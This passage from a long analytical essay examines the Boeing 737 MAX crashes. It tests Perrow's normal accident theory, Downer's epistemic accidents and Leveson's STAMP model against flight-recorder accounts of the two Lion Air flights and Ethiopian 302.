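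The ten-second result dates from 2012, when Boeing had two test pilots deal with a runaway stabilizer in a simulator. One, with good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. The other, with less teamwork on the nose-up trim, took more than ten seconds to reach for the cutout switches and could not stop the aircraft from exceeding its safe speed. Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the MAX's chief project engineer said he first learned of it while preparing for his 2020 interview with committee staff.

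The test showed that a professional test pilot could take more than twice as long to respond as the certification assumption allowed, and that the delay could be fatal. The later version of MCAS can also complete its full 2.5-degree movement within ten seconds.

But the test did not reproduce the accidents. The pilots flew only wind-up turns, in which a pilot steadily tightens the turn, and not a climb after takeoff. In the test, the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot stopped it, whereas MCAS moved it in bursts. The pilots also did not face the other alerts that a bad vane would cause. Two people are too few to show how long airline crews usually take to respond. Ten seconds was not a general deadline, since both accident crews kept flying for minutes after MCAS first activated.

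Boeing's documents rated the failure "hazardous" rather than catastrophic on the condition of teamwork and "pilot training to recognize the runaway." In the original email, an engineer asked whether Boeing could count on pilots who had been trained on the system, or knew about it, to respond quickly, or should assume that some would not recognize the problem soon enough. If the engineer meant knowledge of MCAS, Boeing later undercut its own estimate of the available slack by removing MCAS from the manual. The final wording is less clear, though, and may refer only to the standard runaway drill, which pilots did learn.

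### When the trim wheel becomes too heavy

Once a crew had cut the power, the hand wheel was the only way to move the stabilizer. The 757 and 747-400 have two complete trim systems, but the 737 has one, plus the wheel. Cables connect the wheel to a long screw that tilts the stabilizer. While the stabilizer pushes the nose down, pilots have to keep the elevator raised to hold the nose up. The air pressing on the raised elevator also puts a load on the stabilizer, which makes it harder for the pilots to wind it back.

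Air loads grow with the square of speed, so they nearly double between 250 and 350 knots. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, in a finding reproduced by Satcom Guru, states that the force needed to turn the wheel increases with both speed and mistrim. It warned that this force could become significant when pilots take reasonably longer than assumed, especially at high speed.

Delay makes the trim wheel harder to turn, because MCAS can add more mistrim and the aircraft can gain speed as the nose drops. The crew could take some of the load off the jackscrew by easing their pull on the column, but the nose would then fall further, which is dangerous close to the ground. Lemme believes that a wheel too heavy to turn contributed to the Ethiopian crew's difficulties.

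On an older 737, the hand wheel would also have been hard to turn after a large enough runaway, but the column cutout normally stopped the stabilizer before it moved that far. By letting MCAS bypass the cutout, Boeing also made the hand wheel less dependable.

### Does secrecy remove slack?

Telling pilots about MCAS would not have slowed the motor or made the wheel easier to turn. So Perrow's marks of tight coupling show that MCAS made the MAX more tightly coupled, but not that hiding it did. Perrow writes of an ordinary morning of mishaps that "the system is suddenly more tightly coupled than we had realized", which suggests that the coupling was there before people noticed it.

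Boeing's repairs after the crashes also support the case for tight coupling. According to Satcom Guru, Boeing set out to make MCAS detect disagreement between the sensors, prevent it from activating repeatedly, and limit how far it could move the stabilizer so that the elevator could still overcome it. Each of these changes adds slack whether or not the pilot knows about MCAS. A repaired MCAS that pilots had never been told about might well have been safer than the original with a full explanation.

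A defender of the coupling view can answer that slack counts only if someone can use it. Ohio University's *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow for a university course, says that a system is not tightly coupled if events unfold slowly "on the scale of human thinking times". By that standard, nine seconds is plenty for a pilot who already knows what to do but very little for one who has to work it out. A recovery that depends on a procedure the crew doesn't know therefore gives them no slack.

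Pilots did know the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, but they lacked a reason to start it. In *The Skill Assumption*, van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues analyze this using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between automatic skill, learned rules and conscious reasoning. The first steps of the runaway checklist are memory items, which pilots learn by heart so that they can perform them immediately. But pilots first have to recognize when to begin, and because MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts, the crews strictly speaking never saw the "continuous" movement that the checklist specifies. Older faults also tended to continue a movement that the pilot had started, whereas MCAS moved the stabilizer against the pilot's trim. Crews had to reason their way to the checklist, which van Paassen and his coauthors consider too slow for this kind of emergency.

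Boeing's own description of the pilot's role strengthens this answer. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a Boeing official at a November 2018 meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union denied that MCAS had a single point of failure, because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". If so, Boeing had designed the pilot in as a buffer, and it weakened that buffer by not telling pilots about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing's design instructions called for it to consider removing such hazards, or adding protections and warnings, before relying on pilots.

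The tight-coupling explanation supports training more than disclosure. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that pilots cannot learn to recognize such a failure from paper or a tablet, and need to practice in a simulator with realistic distractions. A paragraph about MCAS in the manual might have left them nearly as slow to recognize the failure. Secrecy still mattered, because Boeing could hardly train pilots to recognize a function it was not telling them about.

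The case for tight coupling also risks relabeling a lack of understanding as a lack of time. If MCAS left too little time because crews needed so long to understand it, the shortage of time came from a lack of understanding, which is the complexity view. The column cutout is the exception, because a pilot told only that pulling back no longer stops the stabilizer would know to use the thumb switches at once, even with no idea why the stabilizer was moving. This knowledge might save only a few seconds at each activation, but the pilot would not need to diagnose the failure first.

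## The case for both labels, and the case for neither

Perrow's theory needs both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In his retrospective essay *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) explains that interactive complexity lets two or more failures combine in an unexpected way, and that tight coupling turns the combination into a cascade. The MAX crews seem to have been short of both understanding and time, so perhaps both labels apply.

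### A case study that uses both

Naor, Adler and colleagues (2020) argue in *Psychological safety in aviation new product development teams*, a case study in *Sustainability*, that Boeing made propulsion and flight control depend on each other when it moved the engines forward and added MCAS to compensate. They call this a tightly coupled link and say it is bound to produce interactions that are hard to foresee or understand. They add that the pilots had too little time to respond, and that the complexity of MCAS kept them from switching it off.

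The study names both properties but hardly separates them. Perrow counts a link that people cannot foresee or understand as complexity, even if the study classes it as coupling. The study's choice of link is also odd, because the position of the engines explains why Boeing wanted MCAS but not how MCAS went wrong. Neither aircraft was near a stall when the software pushed its nose down. The fault ran from a vane to the stabilizer and could have done so wherever the engines were.

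The rest of the study makes little use of Perrow's theory, and its findings and recommendations don't depend on the theory. Because investigations were still under way, the researchers interviewed nobody and relied on official documents and press reports. They sorted what they found under six headings from a framework for safety culture, such as work pressure and competence, and concluded that Boeing's leaders had not been committed to safety while time and money were short. They recommend more simulator training and less self-certification by manufacturers.

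### Does "both" avoid the choice?

Applying both labels to hidden automation is safe, but for an airliner it adds almost no information, because Perrow had already put aircraft in the cell of his chart that combines interactive complexity and tight coupling. One version of this answer, however, includes a claim that neither label implies alone.

Coupling determines how long operators have before a fault becomes irrecoverable, and complexity determines how long they need to understand it. They lose control when they need more time than they have. Suppose a pilot who knows about an automatic function needs five seconds to stop it, and a pilot who doesn't needs a minute. Both crash if the fault becomes irrecoverable in three seconds, and both land if it takes ten minutes. Knowing about the function changes the outcome only when the limit is between five seconds and a minute.

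On this account secrecy does most harm in machines of middling speed. A hidden function can be harmless if it is slow enough, and a fully documented one can be lethal if it is fast enough. (MCAS was messier than this, because the limit moved. A full correction bought the crew more time and a partial one used some up.)

Boeing could have acted on both labels by weakening MCAS and putting it in the manual, even though Perrow thought that complexity and coupling call for opposite arrangements of authority. In his 2012 essay, Perrow recommends a single remedy for both properties, which is to build systems out of modules so that a failure in one does not spread to the rest.

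*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson and her coauthors, describes a case in which local authority is safe even when there is no time to consult anyone. On an aircraft carrier, the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. Aborting is almost always safe there, so the sailor doesn't need a view of the whole system. A MAX crew had something close to this in the cutout switches, but a crew that used them too early was left with the stabilizer wherever MCAS had put it.

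The two properties may not be separate. Leveson and colleagues note that Perrow treated them as independent, whereas engineers usually define coupling as the degree and type of interdependence between parts. Coupling in that sense produces complexity, as Dulac and colleagues also point out. Boeing's connection from the vane to the stabilizer was one design change, but it fits both of Perrow's labels. It added interactive complexity by giving faults a new path, and it tightened coupling because that path was fast. If the properties are not separate, applying both labels counts the same thing twice.

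That is too strong, because slack can change while the connections stay the same, as it did when Boeing later limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer.

### An accident that people could have prevented

Perrow also supplies the best reason for rejecting both labels. In the 2012 essay he reserves "normal accident" for cases where "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails anyway. He excludes Fukushima because the plant's owner, TEPCO, admitted 20 months after the 2011 meltdown that it had known of the earthquake and tsunami dangers and chosen to ignore them. Perrow calls this an accident waiting to happen because of management failures, "aided by complexity and coupling but not caused by it". He treats the 2008 financial crisis similarly. Finance had become complex and tightly coupled, but many people had warned of trouble.

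Boeing also had warnings from one of its own engineers and from its simulator, and it had already built a safer MCAS for the tanker, so it is hard to argue that everyone involved tried very hard to play safe.

If the crashes were not system accidents, they were component failure accidents, Perrow's other class. One vane gave a false reading, and the later steps followed in the order Boeing had designed. A typical airliner has 4 million parts, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024), but this sequence involved only a few of them.

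The MAX crashed twice in five months from much the same cause, which also suggests that the crashes were not system accidents. The sociologist John Downer argues that any particular system accident is very unlikely to recur because it depends on a rare coincidence of small faults. In *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010), he suggests that the exact combination at Three Mile Island might never recur even if the same plant ran unaltered for ten thousand years. He applies this reasoning to the DC-10, where a faulty cargo door latch led to more than one accident. Perrow had counted those as normal accidents, but Downer reclassifies them as component failures because the latch was a single point of failure.

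An article in Communications of the ACM, written after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, blames management. It argues that Boeing's people were "not stumped by the complexity or unpredictability of a new technology" and had put profits before safety. It goes back to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, whose executives cared more about costs and the share price, and to the company's 2001 headquarters move from Seattle to Chicago, far from the engineers who worked on the 737.

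These events are a long way from a decision about a flight manual in 2016. A better piece of evidence in the article is that Boeing offered customers a refund of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to require more pilot training. That gave the company a direct financial reason to keep MCAS from looking new. (The article is careless elsewhere. It dates the Ethiopian crash to January 2019 and calls the crew Egyptian.)

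Understanding Society, a blog on the social sciences, reached a similar conclusion from press reports in 2019, before the investigations had finished. Its post *The 737 MAX disaster as an organizational failure* describes managers who pushed through a control system that could fail in foreseeable flight conditions. The word "foreseeable" matters because Perrow's system accidents are the ones that nobody foresaw.

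Others doubt that anyone at Boeing knowingly traded lives for money. An interviewee in Aerospace America describes many small decisions, each reasonable, that together led to a result that made no sense. This explanation still concerns management, but it is much like Perrow's, with decisions combining instead of component failures. Appicharla, a system safety researcher, begins a review of the crashes with the psychologist James Reason's warning that hindsight tempts observers to wonder how the people involved could have been so blind or reckless. That warning applies less here because engineers wrote down the right question at the time.

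Managerial explanations also tend to be very general. In 2024 an expert panel reporting to the FAA found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University, thinks many of the panel's findings apply equally to other major accidents and industries, according to the Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *How Boeing's organisational failures contributed to 737 MAX crashes* (2024). He is probably right, but failings common to so many industries cannot explain the particular danger of automation that operators don't know about.

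### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

A more radical version of "neither" holds that the labels are too poorly defined to apply to anything. Hopkins (1999), in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, has ill-defined concepts, is wrong in some crucial respects, and is of little use for policy. The complaint about definitions fits MCAS well, since the same few facts about a vane and a motor can support either label. Perrow's 2012 test makes classification harder still, because an investigator has to judge how hard people tried before deciding what kind of accident it was.

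Downer defends the theory on the other counts. He doesn't consider it a flaw that the theory covers only some accidents, as long as nobody applies it to the rest. He also thinks it is useful to know that some accidents are unavoidable, because the only sure protection against them is not to build certain systems. This defense is fair, but it doesn't help anyone apply the theory to the MAX, where Boeing had less drastic protections available.

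Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling matter but object to how Perrow assigned them. He placed whole industries on his chart, although designs within an industry differ. The chart also predicts accidents badly. Commercial aircraft rarely crash even though they are in the dangerous cell, while mining is low on the chart and has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the two properties partly from how often accidents happened, which would make the argument circular. Leveson and her coauthors recommend classifying systems by their design features instead. This is feasible for MCAS, since an analyst can count the sensors and time the motor.

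They also observe that, under Perrow's definitions, a system accident differs from a component failure accident only in whether people could anticipate the sequence. This complicates the component failure label, because at least one Boeing engineer anticipated part of the MAX's sequence and the pilots could not have. Whether the label applies therefore depends on whose foresight counts, just as "complex" depends on whose understanding counts.

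Very few researchers have tried to test the theory with numbers. Frederick Wolf did so with oil refineries and described his method in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). A follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. Wolf compared each refinery's resources with how often it accidentally released hazardous substances, and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong in about one in a hundred such studies).

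"Validated" overstates this result. Wolf treats resources as a factor associated with coupling, so the result bears only indirectly on one of Perrow's dimensions. An accidental release is not necessarily a system accident, and a refinery short of money may have more leaks simply because it replaces its pipes less often. A related paper on a sample of the same size from the same years, *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, controls for complexity and coupling and still finds that resources matter. If that finding is right, resources cannot be just a stand-in for coupling.

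Wolf's most useful suggestion for the MAX is that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. MCAS is a good example, because nothing about flight required a single sensor or a nine-second movement. If managers can create tight coupling, then "management failure" and "tight coupling" are not competing explanations.

### A false but reasonable belief

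Downer proposes a third kind of accident, the epistemic accident, which happens because engineers had good reasons to believe an assumption that turns out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in 1988. The pilots landed the plane, but a flight attendant died.

Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a tear would open a small flap and stop, and had allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. It had pressurized a test section 150,000 times, twice the number expected in the aircraft's life, without producing a major crack. But the test section was new, properly bonded and dry, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flaws in its bonding and flew in salty air. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined and ran past the 40-inch limit. In Perrow's terms this was a component failure, which implies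 that people could have prevented it. Downer argues that they could not, because no test can reproduce everything that happens to an aircraft in service.

In some respects the MAX fits this description. Downer expects epistemic accidents to recur until engineers correct the false belief behind them, and the MAX did crash a second time. Boeing also falsely believed that pilots would recognize and stop an unwanted activation in about four seconds, and its simulator tests, like all tests, left something out.

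The MAX does not fit Downer's category of epistemic accident because Boeing's belief was not reasonable. Boeing could have reproduced the MAX's condition by feeding one false vane reading into a simulator, whereas reproducing the Aloha aircraft's condition would have taken decades of exposure to salt water. Boeing's own ten-second result was also evidence against the belief. Downer foresees that companies might invoke epistemic accidents to escape blame, but Boeing would not have a strong claim to that defense.

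Before the Lion Air crash, a pilot had excellent grounds to believe that pulling back on the column would stop the stabilizer, because it had been true of earlier 737s and nobody had said otherwise. For that pilot, the accident was epistemic in almost every respect. But other people had the missing knowledge, whereas in the Aloha accident it was beyond the reach of engineering. Undisclosed authority can therefore put operators in the same position as engineers at the limits of knowledge, even though somebody else could have explained what they needed to know in a paragraph.

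### A controller with the wrong model

Leveson's alternative to Perrow deals directly with who believes what. Her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control, whereas accident investigators have traditionally looked for a chain of failures. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* illustrates such a chain with a tank that corrodes from water, weakens, and then bursts under pressure.

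The analyst begins with constraints that must hold for the system to be safe. For the MAX, one would be that the stabilizer never moves so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up. The analyst then identifies the controllers meant to enforce each constraint, which may be people, software, companies or regulators. Every controller needs a model of the process it controls, and accidents often happen when that model no longer matches reality.

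The Mars Polar Lander shows how this can happen with no broken parts. According to Leveson and colleagues, the spacecraft's legs produced a spurious but expected signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as a sign of touchdown and shut off the engines too early, even though the legs, engines and software all worked as specified.

Their paper appeared in 2009, before Boeing launched the MAX, but the model is easy to apply to it:

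| Controller | Its model of the process | The actual state |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The angle of attack is too high | The angle is normal and one vane is wrong |
| Pilots before November 2018 | Speed trim or a runaway is moving the stabilizer, and pulling back will stop a runaway | MCAS is moving it and has bypassed the column cutout |
| The FAA official who approved the manual change | MCAS acts only in rare, high-speed conditions | Boeing has extended it to low speeds and raised its limit |
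| Boeing's safety analysts | Pilots will respond in about four seconds | A test pilot has taken more than ten |

MCAS did what its designers had specified for a high angle of attack, and the pilots' corrections made sense given what they knew. The danger came from two controllers moving one stabilizer using different models. Leveson and colleagues cite Jacques Leplat's suggestion that accidents are most likely where two or more controllers act on the same process.

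This covers several things that Perrow's terms leave out. The question "complex for whom?" is no longer a difficulty, because each controller has its own model, and one can be right while another is wrong. Disclosure becomes part of the system, as information the manufacturer should pass to the operator. Leveson and her coauthors say explicitly that manufacturers must tell customers what they assumed about operations in their safety analysis. Boeing did not tell pilots how much its analysis relied on them.

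The model can also include the managers. Control structures change over time, often toward greater risk, and the growth of MCAS's authority during development is a clear example. An analyst can describe the budget pressure, the missing page and the stabilizer in the same terms, without deciding whether the accident was really organizational or technical.

STAMP's drawback is that it fits almost everything, since an analyst can find some controller whose model was wrong after any accident. Perrow may not have succeeded in predicting which systems would fail, but that is a bolder aim than describing each failure well. An analyst using STAMP also has to consider time, not just whether the controller's model was correct, because even a pilot who understands MCAS perfectly needs time to trim the stabilizer back.

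### Preventable accidents still have a structure

The case for "neither" is strongest when the question is whether the MAX crashes were "normal accidents". They were not inevitable, and Perrow's own test excludes them. But the test applies to accidents, so the aircraft could still have been complex or tightly coupled. Perrow allowed for this when he said that complexity and coupling "aided" the Fukushima disaster, which implies that the system had both.

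Suppose a landlord wedges the fire doors open to save on repairs, and a small fire kills people on the top floor. The landlord is to blame, but investigators would still want to know that the smoke went up the stairwell, and how quickly, because that explains why a small fire was deadly.

Motive can also vary while the crew's situation stays the same. If a printer's error had dropped the page on MCAS from the manual, nobody would have concealed anything, but pilots would have faced the same vane and motor and known just as little about the system. Conversely, the same managers could have hidden a version of MCAS limited to 0.6 degrees, and a false reading would have done much less damage. The managerial explanation accounts well for Boeing's silence, but it cannot account for how dangerous that silence was.

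Perrow's terms are also useful to designers who reject his pessimism. Dulac and colleagues take his two dimensions as advice to reduce complexity and loosen coupling. They point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. A firm limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer is the same kind of protection.

The objection that the definitions are vague is stronger against complexity than against coupling. Before any accident, an engineer can measure how fast a motor turns and how much force a trim wheel needs. It is much harder to establish from the design what a crew would have understood, and the best evidence is what actual crews did.

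## Whether the crews lacked understanding or time: three flights

A crew might have had too little time to stop MCAS either because secrecy about the system increased the time the crew needed, as the complexity view holds, or because MCAS itself reduced the time available, as the coupling view holds. Flight recorders captured three flights on which a faulty vane triggered MCAS, so we can examine what each crew lacked.

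### A formula for running out of time

Analysts of nuclear plants have turned this comparison into a formula. In a 2022 manual, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) splits the probability *P* that operators fail at a task into two parts:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t)

*P*c is the probability that they get the task wrong even though they have enough time, perhaps because they misunderstand the situation. *P*t is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Neither time is a fixed number, because some crews are slower than others and some faults develop faster than others. The NRC therefore treats each as a probability distribution:

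*P*t = ∫ [1 − *F*(*t*)] *g*(*t*) d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that a crew finishes within time *t*, and *g*(*t*) is the probability density of the time available. For each possible time limit, the analyst calculates the chance that a crew would need longer and weights it by how likely that limit is. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, points out that a single estimate can hide the risk that comes from variation among crews. Boeing's four-second assumption was such an estimate.

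Suppose crews have 60 seconds to stop some mechanism, and a typical crew that knows about it needs 30. One option in the NRC manual, based on data from control rooms, is to assume that a crew slower than 95 percent of the others takes about 1.6 times as long as a typical one. On that assumption, fewer than one in a hundred informed crews run out of time. If nobody has told the crews about the mechanism and the typical time doubles to 60 seconds, half of them fail. Half of the informed crews would also fail if an engineer made the mechanism twice as fast and left them only 30 seconds. In this simplified case only the ratio of the two times matters, so you can't tell from a count of failures which time changed.

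The formula therefore helps us sort the evidence about the MAX, but it isn't enough to decide between complexity and coupling. For that we need to know what the crews were doing in the time they had. The formula also allows for a crew that would not find the answer however long it had, which simply comparing the time available with the time required would miss. In the NRC's method, *P*c can rise when a situation is unfamiliar or when operators cannot see how a system works, and unfamiliarity can also lengthen the time required. Secrecy could have harmed the MAX crews in both ways.

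| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about MCAS | None | None | A bulletin and a directive on its effects |
| Error in the left vane | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| First activation | 10 seconds, after the flaps came up | 10 seconds, 1 min 53 s after takeoff | 9 seconds, after the flaps came up |
| Later activations | Several, then more when the captain restored power | 26, starting 2 min 54 s after the first | 3, one of them blocked by the cutout switches |
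| Cutout switches | Used at about 10,000 feet, reversed, then used for good | Never used | Used within about a minute, apparently reversed near the end |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed 11 minutes after takeoff | Crashed 6 minutes after takeoff |

### The crew that landed

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error. The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight.

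The crew raised the flaps at about 1,700 feet and had the autopilot on for about a minute. After it disengaged, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the pilots repeatedly trimmed it back up. At around 5,000 feet the aircraft descended, gained speed and became heavier to hold. According to the NTSB, the crew countered several of these movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. When he restored it, the problem returned almost immediately, and he cut the power again. According to the data recorder, the first cutout was at about 10,000 feet and the second was after the aircraft had passed 17,000. The crew flew the rest of the way with the hand wheel.

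These pilots had never heard of MCAS and did not crash, so ignorance of it was not enough to cause a crash. They needed to know only that the stabilizer was moving by itself and that a pair of switches stopped it, not why it was moving. The captain confirmed this when he restored the power and the trouble came back. He could try this because the aircraft was high and under control, and the crew could still trim. Slack can substitute for knowledge, at least for a while, because it lets people try things.

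A third pilot was also riding in the cockpit. Someone who isn't flying or reading a checklist may be better able to notice a wheel turning by itself, so it is hard to say how a crew of two would have done.

The next crew did not learn what this crew had partly understood. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and the warning light for the control column's artificial feel system, but not the stick shaker or that the crew had used the cutout switches. Lion Air's operations manual did not require pilots to report using a guarded switch. Indonesian investigators concluded that mechanics could have fixed the problem only by following the maintenance tasks for disagreeing vanes, and the message that would have directed them to those tasks was not available on this aircraft.

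The aircraft then spent the night on the ground, and nobody corrected the vane, although there was time to do so. This is good evidence that people lacked understanding, though of the vane as much as of MCAS. A captain who had read about MCAS might have connected the trim with the angle of attack and said so in the log. Even without that connection, a fuller report of what he saw and did might have been enough.

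### Lion Air 610

Roger Cox, a retired NTSB investigator and former airline pilot, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped with the stick shaker and the trim and the next had not. Much of the answer is in the recorder data from the second flight.

MCAS first activated 1 minute 53 seconds after takeoff, just as the flaps came fully up. It moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. (A unit is about one degree of stabilizer, and a lower number means more nose down.) The captain called for the flaps to go back out before MCAS had finished. MCAS cannot act with the flaps extended, so it did not activate again for the nearly two and a half minutes they stayed out.

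Then the crew raised the flaps again, and the cockpit voice recorder picked up no discussion of it. As soon as the flaps were fully up, MCAS resumed, and it kept activating until the aircraft hit the sea six and a half minutes later. The pilots apparently did not know that extending the flaps had stopped it. In simulator sessions that December, investigators had crews leave the flaps at their takeoff setting and return to Jakarta, and they reported no significant difficulty.

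The first officer spent much of the flight on the unreliable airspeed readings. The captain first asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed about a minute after takeoff. The first officer could not find the checklist, at one point told the captain it did not exist, and located it 3 minutes 40 seconds after the first request. He then read it aloud between calls from air traffic control, while MCAS activated repeatedly. The checklist was reasonable for the airspeed readings but not for a moving stabilizer. The captain sent for an engineer who was traveling as a passenger and asked someone to look at what had happened, but nobody began the checklist for a runaway stabilizer.

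Meanwhile the captain kept the aircraft flying. Over five minutes and 21 activations, MCAS trimmed the nose down for a logged total of roughly 96 seconds, and the crew trimmed it up for roughly two minutes. The opposing movements nearly balanced because the thumb switches move the stabilizer more slowly than MCAS did. The trim mostly returned to between 5 and 6 units after each correction, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet.

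The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The published transcript contains no mention of trim in the handover. Over the next minute the first officer corrected much less than the captain had:

| Seconds after the first officer took control | MCAS, nose down | First officer, nose up | Trim after his correction | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units | |
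| 21 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 3.4 units | 65 pounds |
| 33 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 pounds |
| 49 | 4 seconds, to 0.3 units | 2 seconds | | 93 pounds |
| 59 | Until the recording ended | | | |

He told the captain twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was okay. By the last correction, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

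The crew of this flight seems mainly to have lacked understanding. The crash came more than nine minutes after the first activation, and the captain could control the aircraft for most of that time. The runaway stabilizer checklist would have taken a small fraction of it. In the NRC's terms, the failure looks more like *P*c than *P*t, because more time on the airspeed checklist would not have led the crew to the cutout switches.

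But the coupling view better explains the last minute. The pilot then flying made corrections of one or two seconds, where the captain had often used six, and lost the aircraft within sixty seconds. With a weaker MCAS, the same short corrections might have been enough. The captain's trimming had kept extending the time available, so there was no single deadline that the crew missed.

The crew might have survived even without understanding what was wrong. Less than a minute before the handover, a controller had told them to prepare to land at Jakarta. If the captain had kept trimming until the approach, the crew would have lowered the flaps as usual, and MCAS would have stopped.

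The comparison between the two Lion Air flights is therefore less informative about secrecy than it first appears. Both crews flew the same aircraft with the same bad vane, and neither had any information about MCAS. Secrecy and the speed of the machine were the same on both flights, so neither can explain why one crew landed and the other did not. The difference lies in what the pilots noticed and how well they shared it. (The second captain had told his first officer that he had the flu, and the first officer had been up since a four o'clock call that changed his schedule.)

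### What pilots learned in November

Boeing issued a bulletin to MAX operators on 6 November 2018, and the FAA issued its emergency directive the next day. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the Ethiopian investigation, reproduces the bulletin's opening. In the bulletin, Boeing explained that bad angle-of-attack data could make the trim system push the nose down repeatedly, that the thumb switches would only interrupt this, and that the cycle would continue until pilots used both cutout switches.

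This told pilots most of what they needed to do, but it described the symptoms without naming MCAS. Boeing presented the bulletin as a reminder of the existing runaway stabilizer procedure. It also warned that the stabilizer could reach its nose-down limit unless pilots fully countered the movement and cut power to the stabilizer trim. A note added that pilots could use electric trim to reduce the force on the column before moving the cutout switches, but like the FAA's directive, it did not require them to do this first.

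According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training. Ethiopian Airlines added both documents to its manuals. It had also asked Boeing questions, and the Ethiopian investigators concluded that Boeing had failed to address the safety-critical ones. The NTSB instead faulted the airline for not making sure its crews were ready to use the instructions.

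Disclosure had begun, but its form made it only a weak test of the complexity view. The next crew to face MCAS knew of a symptom and a pair of switches but had not practiced the failure in a simulator.

### Ethiopian 302

The captain of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had 8,122 flight hours, 103 of them on the MAX. His first officer had 361 in total. Just after takeoff from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, the left vane's reading jumped and the captain's stick shaker started. The first officer's instruments still showed the correct speed and altitude.

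The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, and after the third attempt it stayed on for a while. French investigators later criticized these attempts because the procedure for an approaching stall rules out using the autopilot. But the bulletin had said the trim problem occurs only in manual flight, so a pilot who remembered the bulletin might well have seen the autopilot as a way to avoid the problem.

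MCAS first activated after the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. (SKYbrary has the autopilot engaged, but the NTSB describes manual flight, which fits how MCAS worked.) It moved the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain briefly trimmed nose up, and five seconds later MCAS trimmed nose down again, to 0.4 units. The captain then trimmed nose up for longer and asked the first officer to help, which brought the trim back to 2.3 units. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. They cut power to the electric trim, so the stabilizer did not move when MCAS activated a third time.

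They had found the right switches within about a minute of the first activation, while the Lion Air 610 crew had not found them in nine minutes. This difference would be expected if disclosure speeds up diagnosis, and it is the best support these flights give to the complexity view's prediction that informed crews cope better.

Cutting the power did not save them, because the stabilizer was still more than two units below its position before MCAS acted, and they could then move it only with the hand wheel. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, which follows the cockpit transcript, describes a sound like the crew folding out the wheel's handles about half a minute after the cutout. Both pilots strained to turn the wheel and said that it was not working.

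For about two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up by pulling on both columns while the aircraft accelerated from about 305 knots to beyond its 340-knot limit. The engines were still at takeoff thrust because the false vane reading that set off MCAS had also affected the automatic throttle, which should have reduced thrust for the climb. This helped to keep the aircraft fast, and the speed made the trim wheel harder to turn. In Perrow's terms, an unexpected interaction was reducing the slack.

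Two minutes after cutting the power, both pilots named the left "alpha vane". By then they knew that this sensor had failed and that the trim was the danger. About half a minute before the crash they made two very brief trim inputs with the thumb switches, so somebody had restored the power. The trim rose from 2.1 to 2.3 units. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time and lowered it to 1.0, and the aircraft dived.

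Much of this fits the tight coupling view. The pilots had a roughly correct diagnosis while the aircraft was still flying, but each remaining option had become worse. The manual trim wheel was too hard to turn, and restoring power to the electric trim motor also re-enabled MCAS.

Even so, the crew also lacked some knowledge. MCAS could not push the nose down while a pilot was holding the thumb switch. At the motor's normal rate, about twelve seconds of continuous trimming would have returned the stabilizer to its position before the first activation, and the crew could then have cut the motor's power again. The motor may not have kept that rate at that airspeed. But the pilots made only two short presses, which suggests that they either did not know they had this option or no longer trusted it. They could also have reduced the thrust by hand at any time, which would have made the wheel easier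 to turn.

### Could Ethiopian 302 have recovered?

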